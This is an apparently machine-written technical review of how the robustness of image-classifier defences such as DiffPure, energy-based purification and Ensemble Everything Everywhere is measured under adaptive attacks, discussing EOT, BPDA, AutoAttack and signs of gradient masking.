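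A strict check on errors does not make a weak search stronger. Du, Hill and Cai also returned to the energy-based defence and computed exact gradients through all 1,500 steps. To save memory, they stored only the intermediate images and recalculated everything else when needed. They retrained the energy-based model with smooth activation functions because the original's activations are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero, so exact gradients would have offered no advantage over BPDA.

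With each prediction averaged over 50 draws, the smooth version's accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA with EOT and 6.08% with exact gradients. The original version's accuracy was 53.5% in the retest. Since the two versions differ only in their activation functions, the original's higher accuracy may be due more to the lack of a useful gradient than to real robustness.

In the exact-gradient test, averaging 50 draws instead of using one raised accuracy on unaltered images from 72.16% to 85.69%, but lowered robust accuracy from 7.84% to 6.08%. Averaging makes the model more likely to output the label that most draws give, which was usually correct for unaltered images and usually wrong after a successful attack.

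## Diffusion purification: one defence, several robustness figures

DiffPure, like the energy-based defence by Hill and colleagues, cleans an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Later tests at the same limit gave figures as low as 10.16%, depending on how the attack computed gradients, how many steps and draws it used, and which errors it counted.

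### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure first mixes the incoming image x′ with random noise n:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,n$$

Each entry of n comes from a standard normal distribution, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 test, α is about 0.9, so the noise is typically about five times as large as the biggest change the attacker may make to a pixel value. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps. Each step runs the network and adds a little noise, so each complete purification, or draw, gives a slightly different output for the same input.

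Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. The theorem does not guarantee that they are close enough at the noise level DiffPure uses. More noise hides more of the attacker's change, but it also hides the features that identify the object. In their tests, robust accuracy rose and then fell as the noise level increased.

Purification does not usually restore the original image. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that it increased the average ℓ2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and the originals from 1.08 to 3.64. With the random numbers held fixed, however, the purifier moved similar images closer together, shrinking the radius of their neighbourhood from 1.00 to 0.24, so an attacker's change has less effect. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*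 (2026) likewise finds that purifiers seldom reverse a perturbation and more often smooth it into a consistent response.

### Computing a gradient through 100 steps

A white-box attack has to compute gradients through all 100 purification steps. Standard software keeps the intermediate values of every step in memory, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Purification is also random, so the attack averages gradients over several random draws at each of its own steps. With 20 draws per attack step, an image that survives AutoAttack's rand mode requires 4,000 gradients, or 400,000 backward passes through the diffusion model.

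Researchers have used four ways around the memory problem:

- The identity form of BPDA leaves the purifier out of the gradient altogether.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. Its memory use stays constant, but numerical errors can make the result inaccurate.
- A surrogate process computes the gradient through a shorter purification, for example 10 large steps instead of 100 small ones. The evaluator still tests the finished image on the full defence.
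- Checkpointing, the method of storing only intermediate images that Du, Hill and Cai used on the energy-based defence, gives the exact gradient if the code is correct.

BPDA is a weak attack on diffusion purification. Nie and colleagues measured 81.40% robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT, almost 11 points above their AutoAttack result. *Shared Vulnerabilities* attributes the weakness to how much a diffusion purifier alters even a clean image. BPDA treats the defence's gradient as that of the identity function, which does little harm with blurring or JPEG compression because they barely change the image.

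A long purification can therefore look robust partly because its gradient is hard to compute. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers that add little noise are easier to attack because their gradients are easier to obtain. *ADBM* (2024) tested a version of the defence that adds no fresh noise while denoising. Its robust accuracy stayed at about 41% when denoising was cut from 100 steps to one, so the extra steps gave that version no measurable protection against attacks that use exact gradients.

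### From 70.64% to about 48%

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 images, giving a WideResNet-28-10 classifier one purified copy of each. They ran AutoAttack in both standard and rand mode, with 20 draws per step in rand mode, and reported the lower accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, had a robust accuracy of 65.24%, so DiffPure seemed to lead by more than five points.

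In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked DiffPure using PGD with EOT and gradients from a surrogate process. Later papers quote their result as either 46.84% or 48.28%. At either figure, DiffPure is at least about 17 points behind the adversarially trained network. Lee and Kim also found that PGD with EOT succeeded more often than AutoAttack on diffusion purifiers, and they recommended PGD with EOT for testing them. *ADBM* used exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, and obtained 45.83% for a DiffPure variant with a different sampler.

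Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, investigated why AutoAttack did worse, using exact gradients and 1,024 test images. DiffPure's accuracy was 62.11% under AutoAttack's rand mode and 55.96% under PGD with only 20 steps and 10 draws per step.

The difference was traced to how AutoAttack picks its final image. It accepts an image after a single wrong prediction, even if the error was due to chance. The corrected version classifies each candidate 20 times and keeps the one the model classifies correctly least often.

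| Defence | Rand mode | Corrected rand mode | PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| Version with a smaller diffusion model | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| Version that adds no noise while denoising | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The correction closed the gap on DiffPure and made AutoAttack slightly stronger than PGD on the other two. But one AutoAttack run on the version with the smaller diffusion model still took nearly 25 hours, about five times as long as PGD, so Liu and colleagues used PGD for most of their other tests.

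The corrected AutoAttack and the shorter PGD run gave results within 0.3 points of each other, but both were too high. When Liu and colleagues raised PGD to 200 steps and 20 draws, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell another seven points, to 48.93%.

### DiffBreak: corrected gradients and repeated purification

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that previous attacks used faulty gradient code and poor testing rules. Some of the coding errors are small. For instance, a widely used library for these equations converts the starting time into a different number format. If the checkpointing code does not do the same, rounding errors build up and the backward pass queries the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass.

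On one CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's usual settings, this fault produced an error as large as the true gradient. Kassis and colleagues describe the faulty gradient as nearly perpendicular to the true one, which an error of that size does not imply. If the two gradients have the same length, such an error puts them 60 degrees apart.

They then attacked DiffPure with their corrected code on 256 images. The table compares their results with the previous ones. The last two rows are for a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16.

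| Test | Attack | Decision rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, lower of two modes, 20 draws in rand mode | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | One purification | 46.84% or 48.28% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | One purification | 48.93% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 draws | One purification | 48.05% |
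| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 100 steps, 10 draws | Any error in ten purifications | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 100 steps, 10 draws | Majority vote of ten | 39.45% |

The evidence that corrected gradients matter is weak for a single purification. Kassis and colleagues present their 48.05% as 14 points better than the earlier exact-gradient attack by Liu and colleagues, but the 62.11% they compare it with is rand mode's result before the correction. Liu and colleagues' longer PGD attack had already reached 48.93%. The difference is less than one point, and with 256 images the standard error of a figure near 48% is about three points.

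A second comparison has a similar problem. Kassis and colleagues report 30.86% robust accuracy with 20 steps and 10 draws, about 25 points below the corrected AutoAttack result. They counted an image as broken if any of 20 purifications led to an error, and they attribute this rule to Liu and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues describe the 20 evaluations as a way to choose between candidate images. If that description is right, much of the gap may come from the stricter count.

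The evidence is better where the same attack was run with both the old and new code. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *DiffHammer* that testing one purification understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit an image. When any misclassification in ten purifications counted as a failure, robust accuracy under the DiffAttack method was 33.79% with their code and 15.63% with Kassis and colleagues' code. Under the DiffHammer attack, the figures were 22.66% and 10.16%. Kassis and colleagues found that the older code computed gradients for large denoising steps at images saved from small ones.

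Faulty gradients also explain most of the reported robustness of MimicDiffusion, a related defence that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The input therefore affects the result through a gradient inside the defence, and an attack has to differentiate that gradient again, which common software does not do by default. The developers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy, but Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% with the missing gradients restored and a majority vote over 128 purifications.

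#### What 17.19% and 39.45% measure

The 17.19% figure comes from an attack that purified its current image ten times at each of up to 100 steps and stopped at the first error, so it had up to 1,000 chances to produce an error rather than ten. If an image fooled DiffPure on 1% of purifications, ten tries would produce an error about 10% of the time, while 1,000 tries would almost always produce one.

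The majority vote is less sensitive to a single chance error, and it more than doubled the measured robust accuracy. This attack also stopped at its first success, and a vote of ten can go wrong by chance, so 39.45% may include some images that a fresh vote would classify correctly. But ten draws give a noisy gradient. For one image, Kassis and colleagues found that the gradient estimates kept improving until about 64 draws. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) proposes at least 50 draws as a standard for testing randomised defences.

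The decision rule also affects which attack is best. Wang and colleagues argue that plain EOT wastes effort by including gradients from purifications that the attack is unlikely to succeed against, and DiffHammer concentrates on the vulnerable ones. With corrected gradients and a majority vote, it beat plain EOT on DiffPure by only three images out of 256, but by 18 when one error in ten was enough. Kassis and colleagues dismiss such differences as random variation, but selecting vulnerable purifications should help most when a single error counts. The advantage did not appear on a second diffusion defence, so it is still unclear whether it is more than random variation.

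### The argument that EOT is a transfer attack

Liu and Wei give a different reason for doubting EOT. DiffPure becomes a deterministic model once all its random numbers are fixed. EOT computes its adversarial image from an average over many such models, and the evaluator then tests the image on a new one. In their view, this makes EOT a transfer attack, which computes an adversarial example on one model and uses it against another.

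The mismatch was measured by computing PGD perturbations with the random numbers held fixed and comparing them by their correlation, which is 1 if two perturbations point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Perturbations for two different draws of the random numbers had an average correlation of only 0.0818. The perturbation found with EOT had a correlation of 0.1682 with the one for a particular fixed draw.

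They also measured robust accuracy on a version of DiffPure with about 86% ordinary accuracy:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD on one fixed draw, tested on another | 77.4% |
| PGD with a new draw at each step | 71.9% |
| PGD with EOT | 59.3% |
| PGD with the exact random numbers of the test | 23.7% |

Liu and Wei count the 23.7% as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking through randomness. Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their version with the smaller diffusion model. Robust accuracy was 47.27% when the attacker knew none of the random numbers and 16.80% when the attacker knew them all. It was 45.41% when the attacker knew only the initial noise and 35.25% when the attacker knew only the noise from the denoising steps.

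### A weak attack or real protection?

The low correlation does not by itself show that EOT is a poor attack. Suppose u is the best perturbation for one draw, u′ the best for another, and w the single perturbation that the attacker submits, all scaled to length 1. The highest average correlation that any w can achieve is

$$\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}[w\cdot u] = \left\|\mathbb{E}[u]\right\|_2 = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[u\cdot u']}$$

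With an average correlation of 0.0818 between draws, this limit is √0.0818, or about 0.29. An attacker who cannot predict the draw cannot exceed it on average, even with unlimited computation. EOT reaches 0.1682, a little under 60% of the limit. This shortfall is a weakness of the attack, and more draws could reduce it. The much larger gap between 0.29 and 1 exists because different draws have different weak directions.

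Correlation is also an imperfect measure of success, because many different perturbations can fool the same model. A perturbation may work on a draw without resembling the one PGD found for that draw.

EOT's objective also suits a defence that makes one random prediction, because the evaluator wants to know how badly the model does on a typical single prediction. EOT estimates this by computing a separate loss for each random draw and averaging the losses. Liu and Wei treat this average as the loss of the averaged model when they describe EOT as attacking that model, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the two are not exactly equal for cross-entropy.

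Weak attacks account for part of the apparent protection. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on DiffPure fell as the attack used more computation, from 69.04% with 20 steps and one draw per step to 55.96% with 10 draws and 48.93% with 200 steps and 20 draws.

The defence still gave some protection against the strongest of these attacks. On the version with the smaller diffusion model, robust accuracy was 41.02% against an attack with 200 steps and 20 draws, about 24 points higher than against an attacker who knew every random number. A stronger attack might narrow that gap but not necessarily close it, because there may be no single image that fools every draw.

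Liu and colleagues tried to test this directly by giving an attacker 128 known sets of random numbers. Following the average gradient over all 128 raised the model's loss much less than attacking one known set. They conclude that no single direction works well for every set of random numbers. But they computed each perturbation with one gradient-sign step, so the experiment does not rule out a better shared perturbation that takes many steps to find.

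A majority vote removes most of the mismatch that Liu and Wei describe, because the deployed system then combines many draws, as the attack does. DiffPure still had 39.45% robust accuracy in Kassis and colleagues' test with ten votes, so the difference between an average and a single draw cannot explain all of its robustness. Purification itself seems to give some protection within this budget, though a more thorough attack might lower the figure.

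Randomness gives no protection against an attacker who learns the seed of the random-number generator. The 16.80% and 23.7% results measure robustness against this attacker, who knows more than the usual white-box setting allows. They should not replace the figures near 48% as estimates of robustness for a single unpredictable purification.

Adding more randomness makes these effects harder to separate. When Liu and colleagues inserted an extra random stage into DiffPure's denoising, robust accuracy rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. They had suggested making the attacker's gradients more variable to improve the defence. More variable gradients would also raise the measured accuracy if they only weakened a 20-step attack, so the result needs testing with many more steps and draws.

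### Attacks beyond the ℓ∞ budget

Kassis and colleagues broke DiffPure almost completely by dropping the ℓ∞ limit. Their low-frequency attack uses learned smoothing filters to change neighbouring pixels together, because purification noise easily drowns out isolated pixel changes. The attack limits LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, to 0.05. With a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure kept 2.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one. The pixel changes may exceed 8/255, so these results show a separate weakness and do not revise the ℓ∞ figures.

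*TARO* (2026) repeated the low-frequency attack with 20 draws and measured 0.0% robustness for a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. TARO's own defence, which adjusts the image by optimisation during purification, remained substantially more robust, including against attack images generated against DiffPure. The defence's developers reported this result themselves, as DiffPure's developers did with the original 70.64%.

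The low-frequency attack resembles the Carlini-Wagner attack in that it minimises a weighted sum, here a classification loss plus a constant c times the amount by which the visible difference exceeds its limit. It also averages over random draws. Unlike the Carlini-Wagner attack, it looks for any error within that limit rather than the smallest change that causes an error.

None of these evaluations used the full Carlini-Wagner attack with EOT, so they provide no minimum distances for DiffPure. Computing time is one obstacle. Nine search rounds of 1,000 iterations with 20 draws would need 180,000 gradients per image, 900 times as many as PGD with 20 steps and 10 draws. Liu and colleagues needed about five hours on four graphics cards to run that PGD attack on 1,024 images. At the same rate, the Carlini-Wagner attack would take more than six months.

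## Defences that need their own attack, and signs that a test has failed

Researchers obtained the lower robustness figures for DiffPure by fitting attacks to it, for instance by working out how to compute gradients through purification. Attacks designed around one particular defence are called adaptive attacks, and the usual white-box rules allow them.

A fixed procedure such as AutoAttack cannot fully replace adaptive attacks. *RobustBench* notes that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no fast exact method is known. Every practical attack is a search that relies on the model behaving in certain ways. PGD needs a gradient that predicts how the loss changes nearby, and Square Attack needs scores that show whether a random change helped. A developer can add an operation that breaks these conditions, deliberately or by accident. A standard test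 also influences which designs developers keep, and a design can do well on it either because it is robust or because it stops the test's particular searches from making progress.

### What RobustBench leaves out

Croce and colleagues decided to accept only models that AutoAttack can usually measure well. They exclude three kinds of classifier from the leaderboard:

- Classifiers whose gradients are zero for most images, for example because they round the pixel values. An evaluator would need a gradient-free attack, which is usually weaker, or BPDA, which requires choosing an approximation for each defence.
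- Classifiers that use randomness when they make a prediction. EOT often works against them but is not always enough, and the noise also weakens black-box attacks. Since the label can change between runs, robust accuracy also needs a different definition.
- Classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each prediction, such as a search for a cleaner version of the image. Computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive, and evaluators usually have to design special losses.

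Adaptive attacks exist for all three. For optimisation loops, Athalye and colleagues change what the attack searches over. If a defence replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, the attacker can search over the generator's inputs instead of pixel values. The defence leaves the resulting images unchanged because the generator can produce them, so the attack can skip the loop when it computes gradients. This solution is hard to build into a general tool because it depends on knowing what the loop does.

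Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may bias the leaderboard, but they chose to list fewer models with reliable figures rather than include more models whose figures would be badly overstated. They say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models. The rules currently exclude DiffPure and defences based on random transformations.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies all three rules, so the leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for their k-winners-take-all network, which meets the rules. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered it to 7.40%.

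### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows how much an adaptive attack can change a result. Its developers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan, used AutoAttack and reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 in ℓ∞, without adversarial training. They also showed that an attack with no perturbation limit could turn a blank image into something that looked like the target class. Many robust models have this property, so it suggested that the gradients were informative.

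The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and feeds them all into one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a set of logits. A rule called CrossMax then combines these logits in three steps:

1. Within each layer, subtract the highest logit from all the others and from itself, so that the layer's preferred class scores 0.
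2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, return its third-highest score across the layers.

An example with two classes shows how these steps can mislead an attack. Suppose the correct class, "cat", outscores "dog" in five layers by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. After the first step, "cat" scores 0 in every layer and "dog" scores −2, −3, −4, −5 and −6. The second step raises the "dog" scores to 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4. The third-highest scores are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so "cat" wins by 2.

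Now suppose an attack weakens all five layers equally. The table compares the lead of "cat" under CrossMax with its lead when the model averages the layers.

| Reduction in every layer's lead | Lead with the mean | Lead with CrossMax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 |

The attack makes progress from the start, but the CrossMax lead does not reflect the first two units of it. The gradient is also misleading, because while all the layers favour "cat", the CrossMax lead equals the third-smallest lead minus the smallest, here 4 − 2. An attack that follows this gradient weakens the layer with the third-smallest lead, makes the weakest layer more confident in the correct answer and ignores the other three. With the mean, weakening any layer reduces the lead.

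In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its developers' code and attacked 100 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran each test ten times because the defence is random. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100.

They then built a stronger attack in stages, mainly by replacing CrossMax with a mean while searching for adversarial images. A model with the mean might be less robust, so they tested the resulting images on the full defence, including CrossMax. Accuracy fell there too, which showed that CrossMax had been masking gradients.

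All the figures below are for the full defence. The brackets show the change from the previous row.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% (−7.8) | 34.6% (−13.3) |
| With the mean in place of CrossMax | 32.6% (−21.4) | 22.2% (−12.4) |
| With EOT added | 27.5% (−5.1) | 19.5% (−2.7) |
| With more steps, more draws and the margin loss | 11.3% (−16.2) | 13.8% (−5.7) |

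Replacing CrossMax lowered accuracy more than four times as much as first adding EOT did. That comparison understates the effect of EOT, because the last stage also raised the number of draws, to as many as 100 per step. The table cannot separate the effect of those draws from that of the extra steps and the new loss. If the draws caused all of the last reduction, EOT would account for 21.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 on CIFAR-100. Its effect would then be within 0.1 points of the effect of replacing CrossMax on CIFAR-10, but still smaller on CIFAR-100.

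Zhang and colleagues added EOT after replacing CrossMax, so the table does not show what EOT would have achieved alone. Plain PGD had also already averaged out some of the noise by using 500 steps with fresh randomness. In a separate test on 32 CIFAR-10 images, they varied the number of draws in a 100-step Auto-PGD attack. Using enough draws was crucial, but they found no consistent improvement beyond 100 draws.

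Their second attack used Auto-PGD with the mean, 100 draws per step and cross-entropy. Its budget started at 3ε, then fell to 2ε and finally ε, to find a promising direction before the real limit applied. After 1,000 steps, robust accuracy was 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Combining the two attacks lowered the final figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. With a sample of 100 images, the uncertainty is about three points, far smaller than the 51-point reduction on CIFAR-10.

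An adaptive attack can also contain errors. Because of a bug, the first version of this evaluation measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so after k stages the total change could reach k times the budget. Fort found the mistake. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original images and the original defence.

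### Signs of a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is masking its gradients. They warn that the list may not cover every case, and a weak attack can produce none of these results.

One sign that a test has failed is that an attack with a single gradient step works better than one with many. The iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably become stuck. But beating a one-step attack doesn't show that an iterative attack is strong. On ViT-B/16, the ten-step PGD that Huang and colleagues ran missed more than half of the images that 200 steps broke.

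Another sign of a failed test is that a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has more information. The opposite result is less informative, because the black-box attack can fail for reasons specific to black-box attacks. For example, random noise disturbs the score comparisons that Square Attack relies on.

Attacks should also succeed on every image when the perturbation has no limit. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, and a deterministic classifier must then give them all the same label. On a balanced test set with ten classes, accuracy at that budget cannot exceed 10%, so a higher measured accuracy means the attack failed. An attack can pass this check and still overstate robustness at smaller budgets. Unlimited attacks worked well on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, but AutoAttack still overstated its robustness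 at 8/255. For a randomised model, the check also depends on how success is defined, because no perturbation fools the earlier coin-tossing classifier on both heads and tails.

Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If random search succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is weak, but random search will usually fail in a space with thousands of dimensions. For example, a linear model might rely equally on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If each random attempt moves every value up or down by ε, the best of 100,000 attempts lowers the margin only about a thirteenth as much as the gradient attack does, so random search would need a budget about 13 times as large to fool the model.

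The remaining sign is that a much larger perturbation budget ε does not make the attack much more successful. But even a poor attack usually improves with a larger budget. If an attack always uses only half of its budget, its robustness curve will still fall steadily and eventually reach zero, but the accuracy measured at each ε will really be the accuracy at ε/2.

#### AutoAttack's warnings

AutoAttack's software checks for some of these problems automatically. It warns the user when a model appears to break one of RobustBench's three rules, or when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the result of the gradient-based attacks. Croce and colleagues added the second check after testing the network by Xiao and colleagues.

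On 10,000 test images, the threshold is 20 images, but on 100 images a single extra success triggers the warning. The check can detect masking only if Square Attack succeeds despite the masking, so it does not help in rand mode, which leaves Square Attack out. A warning means the evaluation needs another attack, but it does not show how far the measured accuracy is from the true value.

#### Changing the number of draws

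For a randomised model, evaluators can repeat the attack with, for example, 1, 5, 20 and 100 random draws per step, keeping everything else fixed. They should judge all the finished images by the same decision rule, using fresh draws. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number of draws, the attack needs more draws or more steps.

If accuracy stops falling as draws are added, the attack may still be weak for another reason. Extra draws did not strengthen the baseline attack that Sitawarin and colleagues ran on random transformations, but a different attack broke the same defence on most images. The test is therefore worth repeating with another loss and many more steps.

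#### A test with a known answer

Zimmermann and colleagues devised a test that avoids some of this uncertainty. The evaluator replaces the network's final layer and trains the new one so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget. A sufficiently strong attack should then succeed on every image, so any failure shows that the attack is too weak.

Zhang and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, and the attack passed on only 60% of the images. The developers could have found this problem without inventing a stronger attack. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the adversarial examples planted in the modified network may be easier to find than those in the original network.

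### Oscillatory predictive learning

Three papers from 2026 show how researchers use these checks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) tests a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards a consistent state. Before ordinary training, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. The oscillators start from random states, so the model is randomised.

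Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's rand mode with 20 draws per step. They also used 100-step PGD to create adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50, then tested their own networks on those images. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, and the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Oscillators without predictive pretraining | Oscillators with predictive pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.99% | 86.81% |
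| Rand mode, 20 draws | 64.98% | 76.63% |
| Images transferred from ResNet-50 | 67.05% | 70.59% |

The network with predictive pretraining shows one of the warning signs, since a black-box attack using transferred images, made without knowledge of the oscillators, lowered accuracy six points more than the white-box attack did. Habibi and colleagues had taken the weakness of another black-box attack, Square Attack, as evidence that the gradients were informative, because it left accuracy at 81.81%. The success of the transferred images points to the opposite conclusion, and testing with Square Attack alone would have missed the problem. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger adaptive attack might lower accuracy further.

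Their PGD tests used five draws and five restarts. Accuracy fell from 79.80% with 10 steps to 76.10% with 100, which they describe as consistent with informative gradients. But transferred images lowered accuracy to 70.59%, so the steady fall with more steps did not mean that the PGD attack was close to its limit.

The transferred images also change how much the pretraining seems to help. Under rand mode, the pretraining raises robust accuracy by 11.65 points. Comparing each network's lowest result in the table gives a gain of 5.61 points, from 64.98% to 70.59%. Even this gain is the difference between two upper bounds, and a better attack might lower one more than the other.

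The evidence supports a robust accuracy of at most about 70.6% for this network, not 76.6%. That is lower than the 73.71% and 75.28% that Habibi and colleagues list for two adversarially trained models, which the network had appeared to beat. It is also slightly lower than the 71.29% they quote for DiffPure under rand mode, though later attacks on DiffPure lowered that figure substantially.

A more informative test may be easy to run. Habibi and colleagues also trained a version without randomness and measured 76.81% under the protocol for their main results. Standard mode can test that version with targeted Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack. Evaluators could then try the resulting images on the randomised network, along with images from attacks that use more random draws.

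### The discriminability study

The defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* adds a final stage to adversarially trained networks. This stage compares an image's internal features with a prototype for each class and chooses the class with the nearest prototype. The prototypes combine averages from training with averages from the current batch of images. The defence groups the batch by the labels that the network's ordinary final layer predicts. When one of those predictions changes, a prototype can jump, so the gradient may be misleading.

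To address this problem, the study uses an adaptive attack. The attack searches for adversarial images on two substitutes, the network with its ordinary final layer and a smoother version of the defence, then tests them on the real defence. The study also runs Square Attack directly on the defence. This precaution was useful because an early version of the defence, which relied only on batch averages, turned out to have no real robustness.

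To save time, the study uses three attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR and Square Attack. It cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses only 2,500 images, a quarter of the test set, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy rises by 1.6 to 5.6 points on four CIFAR-10 models and by 0.4 to 1.8 points on three CIFAR-100 models.

The attack may be weaker against the new defence, even though every model faces the same settings. It can use the ordinary networks' gradients directly, but has only approximate gradients for the defended networks. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks with approximate gradients often need more steps, because each step is slightly wrong. Cutting the search to 40 steps could therefore weaken the attack more on the defended networks than on the ordinary ones.

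The smallest gain, 0.4 points, is ten images out of 2,500. If the original and modified networks gave different results on just 100 images, chance could easily produce a difference of ten. The larger gains are harder to attribute to chance, but they could still come from a weaker attack, as the apparent gain from MeanSparse did.

The results therefore show that the new stage resists these shortened attacks better than the ordinary final layer does. To show that the stage adds real robustness, the study would need gains that persist with many more steps and with attacks started from several random points. Each prediction also depends on the other images in the batch, so an evaluator should either keep those images fixed or repeat the test with different batches.

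### The CLIP prompting study

Liu and colleagues' CLIP defence with connected image and text prompts combines predictions from 32 randomly altered views of each image. To test whether EOT would weaken it, they ran 100-step PGD with 1 and 4 draws per step, at a budget of 1/255 in ℓ∞. The table compares the results with those from their main PGD tests on DTD (texture photographs) and Caltech101 (object photographs). "Transferred" models learned the defence on ImageNet, while "16-shot" models learned it from 16 images per class of the dataset under test.

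| Model and dataset | Main PGD test | EOT, 1 draw | EOT, 4 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred, DTD | 38.95% | 34.28% | 28.72% |
| Transferred, Caltech101 | 86.94% | 79.55% | 73.14% |
| 16-shot, DTD | 57.57% | 22.93% | 19.28% |
| 16-shot, Caltech101 | 92.01% | 68.64% | 60.37% |

Increasing the draws from one to four lowered every result by 3.7 to 8.3 points. The attack was still getting stronger when the test ended, so these figures probably overstate the defence's robustness. Liu and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the defence's advantage, because it still beats R-TPT, which also combines several views. But at four draws, that advantage is only two to three points for the 16-shot models. The experiment supports the ranking under this attack but does not rule out gradient masking.

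A larger problem is the difference between the first two columns, where accuracy on DTD falls from 57.57% to 22.93%. The main test of the 16-shot models also used 100 steps and the same budget, and averaging over one draw should add nothing to ordinary PGD. The paper does not explain the gap. The main test may have fixed the random views during the attack, since Liu and colleagues specify that the EOT test did not. Until someone explains the difference, the lower figure is the safer estimate.

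Restarts also had a large effect. Running the attack eight times instead of once cut the 16-shot model's accuracy from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD, and from 85.2% to 54.9% on OxfordPets, a set of cat and dog photographs. A single run had missed many errors. For a randomised model, though, extra restarts also give the attack more chances to cause a mistake by luck, so the finished images need testing on fresh random draws.

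The AutoAttack result adds little reassurance. Liu and colleagues ran only its two Auto-PGD attacks, and accuracy on DTD at 1/255 was 38.95%, the same as under ten-step PGD in the main test. They describe the model they tested as 16-shot, but its accuracy without an attack was 44.86%, which matches the transferred model. The 16-shot model had 62.88%. If it is the transferred model, simple PGD with four draws lowered its accuracy about ten points further than their version of AutoAttack did.

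At 1/255, their lowest results show that robust accuracy is at most about 29% on DTD and 73% on Caltech101 for the transferred model, and at most about 19% and 60% for the 16-shot models. Liu and colleagues' headline average of 65.08% for the 16-shot models across 11 datasets comes from the main PGD test, so it should be measured again with fresh views, more draws and several restarts.
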